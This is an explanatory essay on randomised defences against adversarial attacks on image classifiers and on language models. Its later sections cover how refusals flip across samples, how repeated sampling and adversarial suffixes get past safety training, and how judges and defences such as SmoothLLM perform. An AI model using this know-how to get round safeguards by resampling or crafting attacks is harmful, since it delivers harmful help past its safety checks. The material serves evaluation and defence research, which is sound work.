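A deterministic defence gives the same answer each time an input is resubmitted, but a white-box attacker then has a single known function to attack. Choosing at random between several functions can lower that attacker's chance of success, provided no single perturbation fools all of them. This argument comes from game theory, and its strength depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

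### Two classifiers with different weak points

Suppose an image lies at the origin of a plane and the attacker can move it by up to 1.2 units. Classifier $f_1$ is wrong when the horizontal coordinate exceeds 1, and $f_2$ is wrong when the vertical coordinate does. Moving the image 1.2 units to the right fools $f_1$, and moving it 1.2 units up fools $f_2$. To fool both at once, the attacker would have to move it past the corner at (1, 1), which is 1.41 units away and out of reach.

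A defence that chooses between the two with equal probability for each prediction therefore halves the attacker's chance of success. The table shows the best attack for each number of tries.

| Defence | One try | Two tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone or $f_2$ alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New coin toss for each submission | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| One secret coin toss, kept for good | 50% | 100% | 100% |

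Tossing the coin afresh for each try still protects the image a quarter of the time after two tries, but almost never after ten. Keeping the result of one toss stops an attacker who repeats the same perturbation, but one who moves the image right and then up will always succeed. If the perturbation limit rises to 1.5, a diagonal move reaches 1.06 in both directions and fools both classifiers, so the coin gives no protection.

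In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind for two labels. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for moving images. The best attack then moves only images near the decision boundary. The defender's best reply is to change the labels in that zone, after which a different attack is best. So no pair of deterministic attack and defence is stable. They also show that mixing any deterministic classifier, in suitable proportions, with the best reply to its optimal attack lowers the worst-case risk. In their toy example, an attacker could break eight points under the original classifier, seven after retraining, and 6.5 on average under a mixture.

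Their attacker doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) lets both the attacker and the defender randomise, and proves that approximate equilibria then always exist.

How much a mixture gains depends on how separate the weak points are. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, define a "matching penny gap" $\pi$ for each image. It is the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that one perturbation fools together. If $R$ is the failure rate under the best attack, then

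$$R(\text{mixture}) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[R(h)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\pi(x)\right]$$

In the coin example, each classifier has a failure rate of 1 and the gap is one half, so the mixture fails half the time. If the classifiers have parallel boundaries, a perturbation that crosses the furthest boundary fools them all and the gap is zero.

At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe infinitely many linear classifiers whose boundaries each touch the attacker's range at a different point. An attacker can always fool any one of them used alone, but if the classifier is chosen at random, every perturbation has a failure probability $q$ of zero, so retries don't help.

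A finite version can also withstand some retries. Suppose there are 1,000 linear classifiers whose adversarial directions are at right angles to one another, and the input's distance from each boundary is half the attacker's perturbation limit. One perturbation can fool at most three of them, so $q$ is at most 0.3%, and ten tries succeed at most about 3% of the time. Randomness therefore protects best when it draws from a large set of functions that share almost no weak points.

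### When a deterministic classifier does as well

With only two labels, a defender who can combine classifiers freely does not need randomness to resist a single attack attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every random classifier, some deterministic one is at least as robust against such an attempt.

The fair coin between $f_1$ and $f_2$ shows why. The same classifiers give two deterministic rules. The "either" rule returns label 1 if at least one classifier does, and the "both" rule returns label 1 only if both do. For an image whose correct label is 1, the "either" rule fails only if a single perturbation fools both classifiers, while the "both" rule fails if a perturbation fools at least one. The mixture fails with probability 1, ½ or 0 when the best perturbation fools two, one or none of the classifiers, which is always the average of the two rules' failures. For label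 0 the rules swap roles. The mixture's risk is therefore the average of the two rules' risks, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

In one of their examples, every straight-line classifier has a risk of at least 1/3, but choosing randomly between two lines lowers the risk to 1/4. Their figures imply that a deterministic rule that returns label 1 only when both lines do would lower it further, to at most 1/6. That rule is not a straight line, so randomising helped only because the defender was limited to straight-line classifiers.

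For defences that add noise to the input, the deterministic equivalent is randomised smoothing, possibly with a threshold other than one half. Randomised smoothing requires a vote over many noisy copies of the input, whereas the random defence needs only one copy.

The theorem fails for three or more labels. Suppose three equally common images have different labels, and the attacker can move any two of them, but not all three, to a shared point. A deterministic classifier can give each shared point only one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images. A random classifier that picks between the two possible labels with equal probability at each shared point is right at least half the time on every image, which raises robust accuracy from 33% to 50%.

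One retry by the attacker reverses this advantage, because the random classifier gives two right answers in a row only 25% of the time, while the deterministic one still protects the same third of the images. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several distributions where randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for it to help. The 2023 paper explicitly excludes attackers with $N$ attempts because it concerns average accuracy.

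### Randomised ensembles under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues used their theorem to design a defence called boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one network on adversarial examples, trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first, and picked the second for 20% of predictions. They reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 42% for the first network alone. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 80%.

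With only two networks, the attack could compute the average loss exactly and follow its gradient. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that even an exact average can mislead an attacker. In the coin example, the average gradient points diagonally. The attack stops at about (0.85, 0.85) and fools neither classifier, so the evaluator would measure 100% accuracy when the true worst case is 50%.

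Their alternative, ARC, takes the networks in order of how often the defence uses them. For each network, it adds a change intended to fool that network, scales the total back to the permitted size and keeps the result only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. For a BAT mixture of two small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% under the averaged attack and 40.7% under ARC. The mixture's first network, which was adversarially trained, scored 45.7% on its own. BAT mixtures also did worse than their first network in the nine other combinations of architecture and distance measure tested on CIFAR-10.

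Simple arithmetic already ruled out 61.1%. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023), they note that an attacker can fool BAT's second network on every image. Their mixtures used the first network for about 90% of predictions. An attacker who fools the first network where possible (54.3% of images) and the second elsewhere leaves an accuracy of at most

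$$0.543 \times 0.1 + 0.457 \times 0.9 \approx 46.5\%$$

The same paper gives the exact condition under which a mixture of two classifiers beats both members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their failure rates under attack, and $P$ the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation. The mixture helps if and only if $P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. It is then best to choose each classifier with equal probability, which gives a failure rate of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)/2$. For BAT, $P$ would have to exceed 45.7% of all images, or 84% of those on which the first network is vulnerable. Dbouk and Shanbhag consider a large $P$ hard to achieve in practice because perturbations tend to transfer.

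Low transfer between networks isn't enough either. In their earlier paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag mixed three networks that DVERGE, another training method, had made deliberately different. Each kept about 87% accuracy against perturbations made for the others, but failed against those made for itself. Attacking one network at a time would therefore leave the mixture right about 58% of the time. The averaged attack lowered accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC lowered it to 14.9%. Most images therefore had perturbations that fooled several networks at once, which ordinary attacks had not searched for.

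Randomised ensembles remain attractive partly because they run only one network per prediction. The voting ensembles compared in the 2023 paper needed four to five times as much computation as a single network. The paper proposes a training method for randomised ensembles, BARRE, and claims robustness comparable to that of voting ensembles with a fraction of the computation.

### Attackers who see only outputs

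Randomness has a clearer benefit against attackers who can't compute gradients. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate a slope by moving the image a small distance $h$ in opposite directions, submitting both copies and dividing the difference in scores by $2h$. If each score includes independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the estimate's standard deviation is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

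With $s = 0.1$ and $h = 0.01$, the noise in the slope estimate is about 7.1, enough to hide a true slope of 1. Averaging $m$ pairs divides the noise by $\sqrt m$, so reducing it to 0.5 takes 200 pairs, or 400 queries instead of two. The attacker needs this many queries for each direction at each step of the search. A larger $h$ reduces the noise, but curvature then distorts the estimate.

Gao and colleagues see a use for random pre-processing against attackers who can make only a few queries. The protection is temporary unless the defender keeps changing the transformations, because an attacker could work out which ones the defence uses and average over them on a private copy. In their plain-language account, Gao and colleagues say they found no evidence that such defences work against white-box attackers, except for randomised smoothing.

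Fixing one seed for all images removes this benefit, because both copies then get the same noise and most of it cancels in the difference. A secret seed computed from each image keeps the noise in the estimate, but the attacker can still average over many nearly identical copies. If the attacker needs only one wrong label, the noise may also end the search early by causing the model to misclassify a query.

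### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

Random transformations make a classifier less accurate unless it is trained to recognise transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If a classifier is invariant, meaning that no transformation changes its label for any possible input, attacking the defended model is the same as attacking the undefended one.

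Their theorem concerns a one-dimensional problem with two equally common classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with variance 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of $x$. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, which shifts the inputs and spreads them. Training then moves the decision boundary to undo the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining noise. They prove that as these two steps make the classifier more invariant to the noise, the defence adds strictly less robustness.

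"Robustness" here means the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correctly classified under attack. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.5, with $\sigma = 1$.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share that stays correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
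| Noise added, boundary moved | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise added, boundary moved, large vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column falls as the classifier becomes more invariant, consistent with the theorem. But accuracy under attack, which is measured over all inputs, rises. The noisy defence looks more robust only because it gets many inputs wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the defence introduces.

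They tested the trade-off on ImageNette with up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. Each prediction was a majority vote over 500 draws, and the attack combined PGD with EOT, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of strength 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

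A correlation between gradient variance and measured accuracy can't distinguish a robust model from a poor attack, because variable gradients make a good perturbation harder to find whether or not one exists. BAT's apparent gain, for example, disappeared once ARC searched differently. In earlier comparisons of gradient variance, Däubener and Fischer's more variable networks and Wang and colleagues' switching network all withstood attacks better than their counterparts, which seems to support the same link between variability and robustness. The gaps in Däubener and Fischer's tests didn't come from errors on clean images, but they could come from a weaker attack.

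In one dimension, the attacker can only push an input left or right, so a new draw can't rotate the adversarial direction as it can in a diffusion purifier. The theorem also doesn't rule out a defence that is stable on clean images but varies on altered ones. Gao and colleagues suggest such a defence. They also suggest dividing a task into independent parts, such as the frequency bands of speech, and choosing among them at random. If the model did well on each part and attacks didn't transfer between them, the defence would meet the game-theoretic condition without losing accuracy.

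### Purifiers with more noise

Some recent purifiers deliberately increase the noise. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, replace the noise at every denoising step. In the notation used earlier for DDIM, a step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\left[\sqrt{1-k}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sqrt{k}\;z\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

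where $k$ is the share of fresh noise. Setting $k = 0$ gives DDIM, and their method, DiffAP, uses $k = 1$. Each step keeps only the model's guess at the finished image, $\hat x_0$, and adds entirely new noise to it. To preserve the content, DiffAP also pulls that guess towards the submitted image at every second step.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as $k$ went from 0 to 1. The paper claims an advantage of more than 20 points over earlier purifiers under strong attack, with sampling ten times as fast. The rise with $k$ could come from better purification or from making the attacker's search harder. Better purification may explain some of it, because DDPM was more robust than DDIM in Liu and Wei's tests even when the attacker knew the noise. Testing each value of $k$ against an attacker who knows the noise would show how much of the rise comes from purification.

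*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes a purifier that adds more noise both before and during denoising. That much noise could turn a picture into one of a different class, so a correction step steers the result into a ring around the submitted image. The ring's outer edge keeps the content recognisable, and its inner edge keeps the result away from the submitted image, which, if it has been altered, probably lies close to a decision boundary.

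Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 2.07 percentage points above the previous best. One image takes 1.08 seconds on an H100, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for a method by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times. Nguyen and colleagues say the gain doesn't depend on misleading gradients, but they conjecture that extra noise helps mislead white-box attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. An attack with known noise would test that conjecture directly.

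Neither paper reports its main gain as a worst-of-N or known-noise score, so those gains don't show how much protection a service that allows retries would get. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, changing only the counting rule moved other purifiers' ImageNet scores by 12 to 18 points, several times NADD's lead. Both methods also use the submitted image to correct the output during denoising, so a convincing test has to compute gradients through that correction too, as Kassis and colleagues did for GDMP and MimicDiffusion.

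## Language models whose refusals change between samples

A language model can refuse a harmful request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next, even though the model has not changed. The randomness comes from ordinary text generation, not from a defence. The failure probability $q$ still applies, with each complete response counting as one draw. For a given request, $q$ is the share of responses that give harmful help.

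### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature $T$ sets how much the draws vary. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token, and at $T = 0$ the program always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding.

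Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily safer. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or answers, and the refusing token's score is higher by 3, the chance of an answer is 4.7% at a temperature of 1, 1.4% at 0.7 and about 0.005% at 0.3. If the answering token's score is higher by 3 instead, lowering the temperature from 1 raises the chance of an answer from 95.3% towards 100%.

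Token sampling happens after the network computes its probabilities, so it hides nothing about the model from an attacker who has the weights. But a diffusion purifier's noise changes the function that the attacker has to search.

### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, yet the same request can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explained the cause. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

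A language model's output can vary even with a fixed seed, which Thinking Machines attributes to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the batch size affects the order in which the program adds numbers. Other users' traffic therefore acts as an extra, unintended source of randomness. Fixing the seed reproduces the random numbers but not the exact probabilities that the program compares them with. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

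Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A rounding difference had changed which of two words with nearly equal scores the model chose, and that choice affected the text that followed.

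When the arithmetic was done in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This method is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for a widely used serving program and reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that such fixes add a fixed overhead regardless of how much of the traffic needs repeatable output.

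Most differences in wording don't change whether a model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12% to 58% of responses matched exactly across repeated runs with greedy decoding, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled in the totals, as they do for image classifiers.

### How often refusals flip

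In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose responses received more than one of these labels.

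| Model | $T = 0$ | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1$ | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

One differing response is enough to count as a flip, so the rate tends to rise with the number of responses. The last column covers four times as many responses as the others and also mixes temperatures. Flip rates from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. They also don't indicate how many failures a service should expect, a criticism that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes of earlier work on response variability. An estimate of $q$ for each request would solve both problems.

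Many flips are also milder than a change from refusal to full compliance. The average flip rate over all 20 responses was 24.9% when Larsen labelled responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. It was 11.4% when he counted partial compliance as refusal, and 17.8% when he counted it as compliance. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while no self-harm request was that unstable. Some of the instability therefore reflects doubt about whether a request is harmful.

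Temperature can change how often a model complies, as well as how much its responses vary between samples. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. Larsen suggests this may be because the responses became less coherent.

Larsen also asked how many responses an evaluator needs. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests, and using three responses raised this to 95.1%. But the majority label is the wrong target if one harmful answer can do damage. If the model answers a request 10% of the time, the majority label is still "refuse", and an evaluator who samples three responses would miss the failure 73% of the time.

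### Why the rise slows down

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured what small samples miss. They gave two models 5,694 requests from the safety benchmark AIRBench, sampling five responses per request and then 150 in a separate run. The last row of the table gives the resubmission formula's prediction if every request has the same $q$.

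| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 150 responses | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Requests with a failure in 5 responses | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Requests with a failure in 150 responses | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Expected in 150 with one shared $q$ | over 99.99% | 61% |

The failure rate per response hardly differed between the two runs, so five responses per request were enough to estimate the average, but far too few to find the requests that sometimes fail. Failures were much more concentrated than they would be if every request had the same failure probability $q$. Nearly three quarters of the requests produced no failure in 150 responses from Qwen, although each of these could still have a $q$ of up to about 2% at 95% confidence.

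The shape of the rise depends on how many requests have a very small $q$. With one shared $q$, the share of requests without a failure shrinks by the same factor with each further response. When $q$ varies, the requests that remain after $k$ responses are mostly those with $q$ below about $1/k$. If the density of $q$ near zero is $Cq^{b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$, the share of such requests is

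$$\int_0^{1/k} C q^{b-1}\,dq = \frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more precise version of this, in which the remaining share approaches $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where $\Gamma(b)$ is another constant. With $b = 0.5$, halving the remaining share takes four times as many responses, so each halving requires more additional responses than the last. With a shared $q$ of 0.1, about seven more responses halve it every time.

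Schaeffer and colleagues checked this using data from repeated attacks on several commercial models with 159 HarmBench requests. Success on each request rose at the fast rate, while the average over requests followed the slower power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average down.

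In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
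| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of responses, so sample size doesn't account for the whole gap. Both counts can matter to a developer choosing a model, because Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen in small samples but on more after 1,000 responses. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that scoring a single greedy answer overestimates robustness and can change the ranking of models.

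Two methods reduce the sampling needed to find rare failures. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a distribution where failures are more common and weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate a $q$ of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. Broadwater and Broadwater predicted from the wording of requests which ones would fail later. Among requests with no failure in five Qwen responses, the 10% with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of the failures that the longer run revealed.

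An estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Changing one pixel of an image, by contrast, probably leaves $q$ almost unchanged.

### Mistakes by the judge

Evaluators usually use software to judge whether a language model's free-text response is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of responses sampled, just as the chance of at least one failure does. If the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a model that gives 50 harmless responses has a 39.5% chance of being flagged at least once.

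Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate depends on how responses are judged. They sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests counted as successful was 100% when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some responses without refusal phrases were incoherent, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

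Even the stricter results suggest that repeated sampling exposes real failures, since sampling one response per request had produced no successes under any of the three methods. But 50 requests and an informal reading are not enough to establish how many real failures it exposes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success for several numbers of responses per request and sampling unaltered requests as many times as attacked ones.

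The same caution applies to Angell and colleagues' 10,000 responses per request. A judge with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each response would wrongly flag 63% of requests at least once. The judge flagged just 17.9% of requests on Olmo's responses, so it must have been more accurate than that or have made its mistakes on only a few requests.

Judges can also create apparent flips by labelling identical texts differently, as Larsen's judge sometimes did. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. Judge inconsistency therefore produced at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to one of 643 identical sets. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.1% of responses from these two models. Counting only the responses on which the judges agreed reduced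 the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this may also have removed real changes in borderline responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four common judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. The labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals, so the result describes difficult cases rather than ordinary responses. It is still relevant to repeated sampling, because a search through many responses tends to pick out such cases.

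One remedy in the paper is to require several flagged responses to a request before counting a success. In the example with 50 responses and 1% false alarms, requiring two flags lowers the chance of a mistaken success from 39.5% to 8.9%. But a model that really gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would meet the stricter requirement just as rarely. Someone has to reread the flagged responses to tell a rare failure from a rare judging error, because the number of flags can be the same for both.

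### Voting on answers and checking them

Robey and colleagues' defence *SmoothLLM* (2023) deliberately adds randomness to the request. It makes $N$ copies, changes a random fraction of the characters in each and collects the model's responses. A judge $J$ marks each response 1 if the safeguards failed and 0 otherwise, and the vote is

$$V = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J\big(\text{response}_j\big) > \gamma\right]$$

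where $\gamma$ is normally one half. The system then returns one of the responses that match the vote.

The defence relies on the fragility of adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to a request. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing a small percentage of a suffix's characters often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. DeepFool's small image perturbations were similarly fragile. The suffixes tested were made without the defence in place, so the result doesn't show how an attack designed for the altered copies would perform.

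The majority vote helps only when most copies get a safe response. The system's response has to match the vote, so when most copies get a harmful response, the system returns one that the judge has flagged as harmful, even though refusing would be safer.

Later assessments are mixed. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as effective against suffixes but only moderately effective against attacks written in ordinary language, with a poor trade-off between robustness and normal performance. It instead proposes changes that preserve a request's meaning. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that many such defences need a second model to judge or paraphrase text, which adds computation and may itself need protection. Its method adds noise to the numerical representation of the text and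 takes a majority vote on each token. Both papers promote rival defences, so neither is a neutral test.

Removing randomness is simpler. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, and the average flip rate in his tests was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But as with a fixed seed, any harmful answer becomes largely repeatable. Larsen also recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, although he didn't test it as a defence.

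A system can also check its responses before releasing one. Suppose that $q$ is 10%, and that the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the system generates one response and refuses when the judge flags it, harmful help gets through 1% of the time. If it generates ten responses and releases the first only when the judge flags none of them, this falls to about 0.4%. However, the system then has to generate ten times as much text, and for requests with only harmless responses, wrongful refusals rise from 1% to 9.6%.

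Generating new responses until one passes is riskier than refusing after the first flag. For a request with $q = 0.9$, a system using the same judge would release a harmful response 9% of the time if it refused after the first flag, but about 48% of the time if it kept trying, because each new attempt may produce a harmful response that gets past the judge. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If it consistently misses one kind of harm, checking more responses of that kind won't help.
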